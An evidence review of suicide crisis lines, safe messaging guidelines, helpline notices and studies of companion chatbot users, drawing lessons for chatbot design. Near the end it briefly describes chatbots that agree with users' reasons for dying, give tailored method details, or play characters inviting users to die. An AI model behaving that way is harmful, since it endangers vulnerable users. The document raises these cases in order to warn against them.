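Crisis lines try to provide warmth, checking and referral in a single conversation, usually between strangers. Much of the research on them comes from the United States, where a network of more than 200 local centres answers calls, texts and online chats. The network was called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline until July 2022, when it replaced its ten-digit number with 988 and became the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

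### How a crisis call runs

A guide to 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* divides a call into three phases. The counsellor first builds rapport and finds out whether the person is safe for now. Next, the counsellor listens to what has happened, asks about anything that affects the risk, and works with the person on a plan for staying safe. Before hanging up, the counsellor offers to follow up if the person needs it.

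Counsellors must ask everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a chat, because someone who has already harmed themselves may need help before the conversation can go on.

To judge how much danger a caller is in, counsellors consider the person's desire to die, their intent, their capability and whatever might hold them back. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) explains that desire alone is a weak sign of immediate danger, because so many callers feel it. Desire is more concerning when it comes with intent, or with signs of capability such as earlier attempts, preparations or intoxication. The framework draws on Joiner's interpersonal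 theory and is plausible, but as of 2016 nobody had tested how well these factors identify callers in immediate danger.

A caller is at "imminent risk" if the counsellor believes the caller is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. The counsellor should then try the least invasive step that would keep the caller safe. That could be a plan the caller carries out alone, a friend who comes over, or a visit from a mobile crisis team. The counsellor should call emergency services only if these steps would not be enough, and preferably with the caller's agreement.

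### What listeners heard

The rule about asking everyone exists because helpers often didn't ask. In 2003 and 2004, Mishara and other researchers listened silently to 1,431 calls at 14 American centres. As Joiner and colleagues recount, helpers did not ask 723 callers (51%) about suicide. In 159 calls, the helper knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a method, but helpers asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was already in progress.

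Some of the 723 probably had no suicidal thoughts, since people ring crisis lines about many kinds of trouble. But helpers did not reliably judge whom to ask. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, Kalafat, Gould and colleagues (2007) followed up 801 callers whom centres had classed as not suicidal. Joiner and colleagues report that 52 of them (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 said they had told the helper. The centres had not assessed the risk for any of them.

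By the end of the calls, about half of the callers seemed to the listeners less confused and less helpless, and 40% seemed more hopeful. Suicidal feelings changed less. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, a Dutch study, cites a finding by Mishara and colleagues that suicidal urgency fell in 16% of users, stayed the same in 76% and got worse in 8%. An earlier study of 617 calls, Mishara and Daigle's *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, found that urgency fell in 27%.

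### What callers report

Callers' own ratings are more favourable. Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2*, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers at the start and end of calls to eight centres, and reached 380 of them (35%) again within about three weeks. Intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. Hopelessness and pain kept falling over the following weeks, but intent to die did not, and 43.2% of the people reached had had suicidal thoughts since the call. Intent to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of later suicidal thoughts and behaviour, so counsellors have good reason to ask about it again before hanging up.

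The study had no comparison group. People tend to call when they feel worst, so many would have felt better three weeks later without calling. This is less likely to explain the change within a call, because few crises lift by themselves during a phone conversation. However, callers gave both ratings during the call, and some may have said they felt better to be polite or to end the call. The 65% whom the researchers did not reach again may also have done worse than the rest.

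The most striking figures come from Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*. They interviewed 437 suicidal adults about 13 days after a call to one of 12 centres, and compared the results with earlier studies:

| Service | Found it helpful | Effect on suicidal thoughts or actions |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeline calls (2025) | 97.7% | 88.1% said the call stopped them from killing themselves |
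| Veterans Crisis Line (2021) | 82% | 83% of suicidal callers said the same |
| Lifeline chat, suicidal users (2021) | 66.8% | Nearly half felt less suicidal by the end |
| Crisis Text Line, all users (2022) | Nearly 90% | Nearly half of suicidal users felt less suicidal by the end |

The 88.1% figure (383 people) cannot mean that the calls prevented 383 suicides. It combines people who said the call stopped them "a lot" (69.6%) with those who said "a little" (18.5%). And 111 of the 437 callers said they had been not at all likely to act on their thoughts when they called. Even if all 54 callers who didn't say the call had stopped them were among those 111, that leaves at least 57 who said it had stopped them despite being not at all likely to act. Many callers probably meant that the call had helped them through a very bad time.

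Callers' answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask. When Gould, Kalafat and colleagues asked an open question in 2007 about what had been helpful, only 11.6% of suicidal callers volunteered that the call had kept them from killing or harming themselves. The 2025 interviewers asked directly how far the call had stopped them. An open question will miss people who felt this but didn't think to mention it, while a direct one encourages grateful callers to agree, so the share who sincerely believe it is probably between the two results.

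The 2025 sample excludes callers in the greatest danger and anyone the police had visited against their will, because counsellors did not invite people who had needed emergency services. Of the callers they invited, 77% agreed to be contacted, and the researchers interviewed about 70% of the eligible people they selected from that group. Despite the high ratings, 40.8% of those interviewed had had suicidal thoughts since the call, about the same as in 2007.

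### Text and chat

Text services resemble chatbots more closely than phone lines do. Their lower ratings do not show that typing works less well than talking, because the services reach different people and collect ratings differently. The chat and text services used automated surveys, and it is easier to give a poor rating on a form than to an interviewer.

Crisis Text Line texters who scored high on scales of depression, anxiety or social isolation were less likely to find the conversation useful, and more likely to say that they felt more depressed, overwhelmed or suicidal at the end of it. As with the card holders who phoned in Bristol, this may only mean that they were worse off to begin with. But a text service can have good average ratings and still do little for its most isolated users, so a developer should report results for those users separately.

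### Which calls go well

Good conversations have similar features across studies of calls, chats and texts. Mishara and colleagues found that calls ended better when helpers were supportive, made good contact with the caller and worked through the problem with them. Callers in the 2025 interviews were less likely to have suicidal thoughts again if they felt that the counsellor had connected with them (odds ratio 0.76 for each step on a four-level scale, 0.64 to 0.91), solved problems with them (0.87 per step on an eight-level scale, 0.79 to 0.95) or helped them stay safe (0.87 per step, also on eight levels, 0.80 to 0.95).

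These links may run in either direction. A counsellor can connect more easily with a caller who is already calming down, and someone who has felt suicidal again may remember the call less favourably. Gould and colleagues also did not adjust for how much danger callers had been in. Among those who had been extremely likely to act, 51.6% had suicidal thoughts again, compared with 27.9% of those not at all likely to act. If callers in less danger also found their counsellors warmer, the difference in danger would account for some of the association.

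To find out whether a helper's behaviour affects how a call goes, researchers have to change that behaviour. Gould and colleagues did this in *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2013). The training teaches helpers to talk through a person's reasons for dying and for living, then agree on a safety plan. The researchers randomised the order in which 17 centres received it and used the centres still waiting as the comparison. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls from suicidal people. Callers who spoke to helpers with the training were more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call.

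Training changed surprisingly little of what the helpers did. They did not assess risk more thoroughly, but callers did better when helpers explored their reasons for living and the friends or relatives who might support them. This is some of the best evidence that the content of a conversation matters, though the trial randomised only 17 centres and its outcomes were impressions formed during the call. It also compared trained helpers with helpers without the training, so it can't show how much better a call is than no call.

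A plan may help too, though the evidence is mixed. In the 2025 interviews, two thirds of callers had made a plan for what to do if they became suicidal again. Of these, 73.4% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of those without one. But callers with a plan were about as likely as others to have suicidal thoughts again. A plan could protect someone by changing what they do when the thoughts return, but the interviews did not measure this.

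### Follow-up and referral

Roughly two in five callers have suicidal thoughts again within about two weeks, so a single call is often not enough. The Lifeline began recommending follow-up in 2012, and 988 Lifeline (2025) now requires centres to offer it to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours. With follow-up, the centre contacts the person instead of waiting for them to call, much like the calls in the French and WHO trials, except that the person has already asked for help once.

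The main American evidence on follow-up calls is another set of interviews, from 2018. Of the callers who received them, 80% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves and 90.6% said the calls had kept them safe. People with a higher risk score or an earlier attempt were more likely to say so. This is encouraging because texters in worse difficulty rated a single conversation less favourably. But the study shares the weaknesses of the other interviews, and it can't separate the effect of follow-up from that of time.

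Referrals alone achieve less than their place in crisis protocols suggests. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, found that about half of the callers given a mental health referral used it. Lack of health insurance and their own beliefs about mental health problems kept some callers from following up. In the 2025 interviews, getting a referral made no visible difference to any outcome. Yet researchers sometimes count a referral as a success. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 646 calls to the veterans' line in which 84% ended "favourably", meaning the problem was resolved or the caller got a referral. The review rates that study as at high risk of bias.

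### Suicide deaths after the launch of 988

It is much harder to establish whether crisis lines reduce suicide in a whole population. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* said that no empirical study had shown such an effect. The launch of 988 offered a new opportunity to look for one, because it came with more than $1.5 billion for centres and staff, and contacts more than doubled.

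In a research letter published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, Patel, Liu and Jena used deaths from 1999 onwards to forecast how many people would have died by suicide if earlier trends had continued. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024, 4,372 fewer than the 39,901 forecast.

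| Group | Growth in answered calls | Suicide deaths compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | | 11.0% lower (8.7% to 13.1%) |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states with the most growth in calls | 146% | 18.2% lower (15.2% to 21.1%) |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states with the least growth in calls | 24% | 10.6% lower (7.9% to 13.2%) |
| Ages 65 and over, whole country | | 4.5% lower (1.8% to 7.1%) |

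Suicides among young people did not fall similarly in England, which had no comparable change to its crisis lines. Cancer deaths in the United States did not change either, so a general problem with the forecast is less likely. The comparison between states is the most persuasive evidence, because a line that saves lives should save more where more people use it.

But the same comparison suggests that 988 accounts for only part of the fall. Deaths were 10.6% below the forecast even in the states where calls grew much less. A straight line through the two groups of states implies a fall of about 9% in a state with no growth in calls. That estimate is weak because it rests on two points, and better-funded centres might save more lives without answering more calls. Still, something else probably lowered youth suicide in these years. The smaller fall among older people, who use the line less,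 also fits that explanation.

The choice of age group is another reason for caution. In Harvard's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026), Patel said that the effect looked slight when the team first examined all ages, and that the decline among the young appeared when they broke the figures down. Checking younger people separately was reasonable because they use 988 more, but the researchers did not predict this subgroup result, so it is more likely to be due to chance than one they had predicted.

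Later figures do not settle whether 988 reduces suicides. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that suicides at all ages peaked in 2022, fell through 2024 and then rose by nearly 250, or about half a percent, in 2025. Use of the line grew throughout, and KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that contacts in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier. The rise in suicides was small and might have been larger without 988, but more contacts do not automatically bring fewer deaths.

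988 may well have prevented some suicides among young people, though probably far fewer than 4,372. Low use also limits what it can do. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use it, so a chatbot that responds to suicidal thoughts by displaying the 988 number is offering a service that most people in crisis do not use.

### Emergency help, with and without consent

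Some callers are in such danger that conversation may not be enough. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) draws on reports from 132 helpers about 491 calls that the helpers judged to involve imminent risk. On 76.4% of these calls, the person agreed to at least one step to stay safe. Helpers sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19.1% of the calls and without it on 24.6%. On 39.1%, the danger eased enough that emergency services weren't needed.

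The case for sending help without consent is based on people who have already begun an attempt. They may lose consciousness or be unable to think clearly, and many are ambivalent. In the calls that Mishara and colleagues monitored, 33 people had an attempt in progress. Eight changed their minds during the call, and helpers were known to have sent emergency services to six. In the other 19 calls, the researchers listening in heard nothing that reduced the danger. Nobody knows how many of those 19 people survived, but a service that doesn't act consistently on such calls is hard to defend.

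The Lifeline responded in 2010 with a policy on imminent risk. Drapeau (2024) recounts in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* that helpers in the 2016 study, which used data from 2012, sent emergency services in 76.8% of attempts in progress. The real change is probably smaller than the difference between these figures, because the later one comes from helpers' own reports, and only on calls where they had recognised imminent risk. The earlier listeners also heard calls where helpers had missed the risk.

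Critics argue that forced intervention can harm people and drive them away from help. Someone may face armed police at the door, a night in hospital against their will and a large bill. Speaking of Suicide (2022), a suicide prevention website, quotes a reader who said many people feel betrayed by a welfare check and decide "I will never use a crisis hotline again". It also describes counsellors who called the police on people with suicidal thoughts but no plan or intent to act. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), which draws on a survey and interviews with people who have used hotlines, calls for an end to all interventions without consent.

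The Lifeline acknowledges in its policy that involuntary rescue may traumatise people and deter them from seeking help again. Defenders and critics of involuntary rescue therefore disagree mainly about whether it is ever justified despite these risks. None of these studies followed people after emergency services were sent to find out how many survived, how many were later glad of the intervention and how many never called again.

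Crisis centres rarely send emergency services without the caller's consent, but they do so much more often when the caller is in imminent danger. Drapeau, who works for the non-profit that runs the network, analysed nearly two million calls answered between late 2019 and 2023. Centres sent emergency services on 2.0% of all calls, and without consent on about 0.8%. On calls involving imminent risk, they sent them without consent 24.8% of the time. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that calling 988 would bring the police. That fear is out of proportion for most callers, but someone close to acting on suicidal thoughts has good reason to expect that saying so could bring the police, and may not say so as a result.

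How a call was handled also depended on which centre answered it. In 2007, one centre sent emergency services in response to 0.5% of its calls and another in response to 8.5%. Differences between callers may explain some of this seventeenfold gap, but its size suggests that the centres were applying different standards.

988 Lifeline (2024) now requires centres to look for alternatives before calling 911. Its policy guide also advises staff to review every dispatch with a supervisor and ask whether a less invasive response could have worked. Critics doubt that such rules change much. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that an earlier revision, which dropped the term "active rescue", was functionally "not that different" from the policy it replaced.

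The Lifeline requires centres to try to confirm that help arrived. A counsellor can stay on the line until they hear responders arrive, or check with the 911 centre, the hospital or the person directly. If help did not arrive, the counsellor can call the person again, ask a friend or relative to visit, or pass the details to a mobile crisis team. These checks are necessary even when a trained human has decided to act, because in Drapeau's figures responders could not find the person in about one dispatch in seven.

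## How talk about suicide harms or protects: safe messaging guidelines

Crisis-line counsellors can choose their words for one caller, but newspapers reach many readers at once, including some who are already thinking about suicide. Safe messaging guidelines advise journalists and others on how to speak publicly about suicide without raising anyone's risk. The best-known test of these guidelines took place in Vienna.

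### Vienna in 1987

Suicides on Vienna's underground rose sharply from 1984, and the newspapers covered them in great detail. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines for journalists and began talks with the press.

*Medierna har ett ansvar för självmordspreventionen* (Thorson, 1998), an article in a Swedish medical journal, describes the guidelines. The association assumed that a report was more likely to prompt imitation if it described how the person died, made the death seem baffling or romantic, or gave one simple explanation. It assumed the effect would be stronger if the report appeared on the front page, had the word "suicide" in the headline, included a photograph of the person or praised their courage. Reports could weaken the effect by describing alternatives, such as where to get help, and by covering crises that had not ended in suicide.

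Suicides and attempts on the underground fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to three in the second, according to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck found in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* that the numbers were still fairly low in 1996.

If the risk had been the same in both halves of the year, chance would produce a drop this large only about one time in 2,000. But the association acted after a sharp rise, and numbers that have just peaked tend to fall anyway, so the drop is weaker evidence than the years of low numbers that followed. The first Vienna study also found no significant link between clusters of suicides and press reports, although imitation should have produced one. Some people might also have killed themselves elsewhere instead, so fewer suicides on the underground does not necessarily mean fewer in the city.

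It is also unclear what the newspapers changed. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) describes an agreement to stop reporting suicides altogether, whereas Thorson describes coverage that became sparser and more factual. If the newspapers mostly stopped reporting suicides, the Vienna results are evidence for saying less about suicide but offer little guidance on how to talk about it.

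### Imitation after celebrity deaths

Researchers call a rise in suicides after media coverage the Werther effect, after a Goethe novel of 1774 that people blamed for a wave of imitation. The best estimate of its size comes from Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a 2020 meta-analysis of studies that compared suicides before and after media reports:

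| What the media reported | Outcome | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's death by suicide (14 studies) | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
| The method a celebrity used (11 studies) | Suicides by the same method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| Suicide in general (5 studies) | All suicides, for each extra article | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |

The celebrity studies typically tracked suicides for about four weeks. At the current American suicide rate, a 13% rise over that time would mean nearly 500 more deaths. Because total suicides rose, the reports seem to have done more than change which methods people used.

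The true average may be smaller. Small studies that found no rise seem to be missing from the literature, and three of the 14 studies concerned the actor Robin Williams. Counting his death only once lowers the ratio to 1.10. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* reports no apparent increase there after Williams died, although studies elsewhere found one. On the other hand, the average includes regional politicians whom few people had heard of. Studies of entertainers gave a ratio of 1.17, compared with 1.08 for other celebrities, which fits the idea that people imitate someone they identify with.

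The result for general reporting does not rule out harm. At the top of its confidence interval, ten extra articles would raise suicides by about 8%. Most of these studies looked only at the following day or week. They also combined reports that may do harm with reports that may protect.

*A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, an analysis of a century of Austrian newspapers, groups the features that guidelines warn against into four categories: information about methods, information about places, anything that invites identification with the person who died, and prominence. Suicide rates were higher when newspapers published a lot of such reporting. This is a correlation, and newspapers may print more about suicide when more people die by it.

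### Stories of people who coped

In 2010 Niederkrotenthaler, Etzersdorfer and colleagues analysed 497 Austrian media items and found slightly fewer suicides after reports about people who had got through a suicidal crisis. They named this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to end his life until others talk him out of it.

The evidence that hopeful stories protect people is of a better kind than the evidence that harmful reports hurt them, because researchers can ethically randomise people to read only the hopeful ones. In a typical trial, one group reads or watches a personal story of recovery and the other gets something unrelated to suicide. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022) pooled the trials in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*. Among people with some vulnerability to suicide, the stories reduced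 suicidal ideation by 0.22 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.39). This means the average person who saw such a story then had milder suicidal thoughts than roughly 59% of the comparison group. The stories had no clear effect on people's attitudes to seeking help or their intentions to seek it.

The effect is small, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The researchers had always planned to analyze vulnerable people separately, but they made this the main analysis only after registering the study. These people matter most, and the stories do not seem to have upset them. *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation* (2019) found that a printed story appeared to benefit people who had recently attempted suicide, and that the materials did not raise short-term risk.

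Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2021) followed 172 patients for a week. *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (Braun, Till and colleagues, 2021) followed 299 teenagers for four weeks. Both trials were too small and short to measure effects on suicide attempts or deaths.

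### What the WHO guidelines ask for

The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention last updated their guidelines for the media in 2023. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) lists all 14 recommendations. Some have much more evidence behind them than others. In this table, "tested" means that randomised trials support the rule, "observed" means that population data support it, and "expert judgement" means that it rests mainly on specialists' opinions.

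| What the guidelines ask of the media | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tell stories of coping and seeking help | Tested | Small fall in suicidal thoughts |
| Leave out the method | Observed | Rise in suicides by the reported method |
| Take special care with celebrity suicides | Observed | Rise in all suicides |
| Keep suicide out of the top story and don't repeat the coverage | Observed | Larger risk after prominent, extensive coverage |
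| Leave out the place | Observed | Larger risk after detailed descriptions |
| Teach accurate facts about suicide | Observed | Larger risk after reports that spread myths |
| Don't sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution | Observed, weakly | Larger risk after reports that depict suicide as inevitable |
| Give accurate information on where to find help | Observed, no clear benefit | Search-engine data, described below |
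| Don't reduce a suicide to one cause | Expert judgement | |
| Avoid sensational headlines, photographs, recordings, links and details of suicide notes | Expert judgement | |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved people or people who have been suicidal | Expert judgement | |
| Recognise that the subject may affect journalists too | Expert judgement | |

A rule based on expert judgement may still be right. A newspaper loses little by leaving out a suicide note, and no ethics committee would approve a trial that printed some notes to test their effect on readers.

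Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 14 studies that compared journalists' reporting on suicide before and after guidelines came out, and found clear improvement on three recommendations. Afterward, articles were 33% more likely to leave out the method, 56% more likely to educate readers and 16% more likely to avoid attributing suicide to a single cause. For most of the other recommendations, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether reporting had improved.

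Only three studies measured suicides, and together they give a rate ratio of 0.97 (0.84 to 1.11), though their results varied widely. Austria had the largest fall, clearest in regions where the press worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines, while the two Canadian studies were less encouraging. The regional pattern is better evidence than the drop in suicides on the underground, because it links fewer deaths to more cooperation from the press. But all three studies compare one period with another, and the Austrian one spans 35 years, in which much else changed.

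### #chatsafe and young people online

The WHO guidelines are written for journalists and editors, whereas the Australian programme #chatsafe advises young people who talk about suicide on social media, where anyone can publish and a friend may be in danger at that moment. *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how the current edition was developed by the Delphi method, in which panels of experts rate possible statements over several rounds and keep those that most of them endorse. Young people made up one of the panels. The guidelines as a whole are therefore based on expert judgement, though some of the advice overlaps with media rules that are better supported.

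The programme covers how to talk safely about suicide, share one's own suicidal thoughts, respond to someone who may be suicidal, and write about someone who has died. One set of posts explains how to add a content warning that lists support services.

Two evaluations had favourable results, but neither had a control group. One, *Acceptability and Potential Impact of the #chatsafe Suicide Postvention Response*, tested six weeks of content on young people who had been exposed to a suicide or suicide attempt in the previous two years.

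A randomised trial should give a more reliable answer. It enrolled 908 people aged 16 to 25, according to its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial register (ANZCTR, *Testing the impact of the #chatsafe social media intervention*, 2022). Half were to get 24 #chatsafe posts over eight weeks, and the other half the same number of posts about sexual health. The researchers finished collecting data in May 2024. La Sala, Carrotte and colleagues wrote in *The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model* (October 2026) that the results were still being prepared for publication.

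Even a good result would leave the main question open. The trial's primary outcome is how safely participants say they communicate about suicide, scored on a questionnaire the team designed. This outcome does not measure what happens to the people who read participants' posts or receive their replies.

### Does asking about suicide raise the risk?

Reviews have found no sign that asking someone directly about suicide puts the idea into their head, though many people fear it could. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) covers 13 articles and reports no significant harm from asking. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* pools 18 studies and reports slightly less suicidal ideation afterwards (by 0.13 standard deviations) and lower odds of suicidal behaviour (odds ratio 0.71).

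The second review's evidence of benefit is weaker than its evidence of no harm, because the review compares suicidal thoughts before and after the questions, and some people would have felt better anyway.

Randomised evidence avoids that problem. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* summarises a trial in which Gould and colleagues asked only some school students about suicide. The students who were asked were no more likely than the others to report suicidal ideation afterwards. High-risk students, such as those with depression or an earlier suicide attempt, were if anything less distressed and less suicidal if they had been asked.

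The crisis-line studies showed that helpers who do not ask about suicide can overlook suicidal callers. Software can also miss suicidal thoughts when it does not ask. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, a September 2026 study, used a language model to judge from people's written answers how much support they needed. The model tended to miss suicidal thoughts until the researchers added an explicit question about them. Part of the improvement came from how the study defined need, because the therapists whose ratings served as the standard had just assessed each person's suicidality. The finding is still plausible, because many people do not mention suicidal thoughts unless asked.

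A chatbot that suspects a user may be suicidal should therefore ask about it in plain words. But the evidence comes from researchers who asked a limited number of times and usually had a plan for anyone who said yes. It does not cover a chatbot that asks every night, or one that asks and then has no help to offer.

### Does showing a helpline number help?

Search engines began adding helpline notices to suicide-related results in 2010, and many chatbots now do something similar. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) compared Google and Bing searches from 2016 and 2017. Google showed notices in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan, but Bing showed them only in the United States and Britain. If notices change what people do, Google and Bing users in Hong Kong and Taiwan should have behaved differently after suicide-related searches.

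Cheng and Yom-Tov found no significant difference and concluded that notices do no harm and little measurable good, but their data can't really establish either conclusion. In Hong Kong, 36% of Google users went on to search for suicide methods, compared with 26% of Bing users. These percentages imply only about 50 users in all, so the apparent adverse effect could easily be chance. In a separate model of what people clicked on, the estimated effect of displaying a notice was so imprecise that the true effect could be almost anything.

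The study also compared people who clicked on a notice with people who saw one but did not click. Later suicide-related searches were about equally common in both groups (38.6% and 40.1%). But someone who read the number and phoned it without clicking would be counted as a person the notice failed to reach.

The other search results on the page may matter more than the notice. People whose results contained more prevention pages were more likely to look for prevention information in the following week (hazard ratio 1.18), and no other variable in the model predicted this. Cheng and Yom-Tov recommend keeping the notices and putting more effort into improving the rest of the page.

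Advertisements are another way to reach people who search. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* describes a campaign in which many people clicked on a prevention advertisement even though a hotline banner probably appeared above it, and many then called the national hotline from the page they reached. The paper plausibly concludes that the banner alone is not enough, though some callers might have used the banner if the advertisement had not been there. *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) compared advertisements that named suicide with others that did not. It also measured engagement, and none of this work shows whether anyone was safer.

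The clearest example of people using a crisis number involves a song by the American rapper Logic, whose title is the Lifeline's old phone number. Scotti Requena and colleagues cite it as an example of the Papageno effect because calls rose substantially. The song gave listeners the number along with a story about why someone might call it. A chatbot that pastes in the same two lines whenever a user mentions suicide gives no such reason, and a person who has just confided something painful may take it as a dismissal, though none of these studies measured that reaction. Chatbots should show the number because doing so takes little effort and some people will use it, but developers have no grounds for assuming that it protects users.

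### From a mass audience to a private conversation

Media rules have to be safe for the most vulnerable reader among perhaps a million, because a journalist cannot know who is reading. A chatbot is talking to one person, who may have just explained how they feel, so some of the rules become more important and others become misleading.

The rule against describing suicide methods applies fully to chatbots. Newspaper readers get only the detail the reporter included, while a chatbot user can ask for more, say what they have at home, and try again if the first answer is vague. How much more dangerous this is hasn't been measured, and nobody should run an experiment to find out. If a few lines in a newspaper can affect how readers die, an answer fitted to one person's situation is unlikely to be safer.

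The rule against presenting suicide as a solution probably also matters more in conversation than in articles. An article can normalise suicide only in general, whereas a chatbot that tends to agree with its user can endorse that person's own reasons for dying, in their own words and over many evenings. The evidence for the media rule is weak, and only evidence from private conversations would show how large the effect is there, but developers shouldn't wait for it before preventing such replies.

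Media rules that limit attention to suicide transfer badly to chatbots. Vienna's newspapers may have helped by saying nothing, and guidelines still discourage repeated coverage, because silence keeps the idea from readers who weren't thinking about it. But a user who says they want to die is already thinking about it and needs a reply. Research on asking about suicide supports discussing it directly rather than changing the subject or avoiding the word. Repeated newspaper coverage also spreads the subject to more people, but when a user brings up suicidal thoughts every night, the repetition may be a sign that they are getting no better.

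Identification is harder to judge. Celebrity deaths seem to affect people who feel close to the celebrity, and some users feel close to a companion chatbot, which can play a character who longs to die or invites the user to die with them. Niederkrotenthaler (2021) noted that guidelines for entertainment media existed, even though researchers had studied its effects far less than those of news. Until there is better evidence, the cautious course is to treat a character's lines as if the chatbot had said them directly, since the user reads the same words either way.

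Hopeful stories could in principle work better if a chatbot chose one to suit the user. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reports experimental evidence that influencers' posts about recovery can protect people, and followers often feel they know an influencer personally. But those stories come from people, and the effect seems to depend on a personal account. A chatbot has not survived a suicidal crisis, so it would be lying if it told such a story as its own. It could pass on a real person's account, but the trials tested stories that researchers chose in advance and showed to everyone in the group, not stories that software picked during a crisis.

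#chatsafe comes closer to a chatbot's situation, because part of it concerns replying to someone who may be suicidal. Even so, its advice is for a friend, who can ring the person, tell a parent or go round to the house.

It is also easier to check whether newspapers follow safe messaging guidelines than whether chatbots do, because newspapers are public. Researchers could read the 14,638 articles used in the study of Austrian reporting, and critics can complain the morning after an editor breaks the rules. When a chatbot breaks them, usually only the user sees it, and outside researchers can't count such replies unless the user or the company shares the conversation.

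## Studies of companion chatbots and lonely users

Usually only the user sees their conversations with a chatbot, so researchers have surveyed users and paid some of them to share their chats. They have also given people chatbots to talk to and, most recently, paid people to stop using them.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, so people could not easily switch to another.

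Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). This effect is small, with the average person in the two-week group ending up less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not measurably improve. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. That figure is less reliable because the groups answered the final survey at different rates (76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group).

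Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, and some may have reported a more active social life because they expected one. Most were also not companion users, as 84.4% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity and a fifth had never used it socially. The trial therefore can't show what happens when an isolated person loses a chatbot they confide in.

It does suggest that an ordinary assistant can reduce contact with other people. In 7.7% of written answers about their social lives, people in the two-week group said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Many people who confide in chatbots do so to avoid burdening anyone. If they also stop asking for small favours, they may have fewer chances to find out that others don't mind helping.

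### What Character.AI users reported

The Stanford study *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest to combine surveys with real companion conversations. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. The study surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. For an extra $20, 237 of them also shared chats, which came to 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. One language model summarised each session and another classified the summary by purpose. Human checkers agreed with the models more than 90% of the time.

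Companionship was much more common in users' descriptions and chats than in their stated reasons for using the app. Only 11.8% of users gave it as their main reason, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner", and 92.9% of those who shared chats had at least one companionship conversation. A developer who relies on users' stated reasons will miss most companionship use. Among conversations in which users revealed a lot about themselves, 18.0% touched on suicidal thoughts. This is a percentage of selected conversations rather than of users, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's estimate for weekly users.

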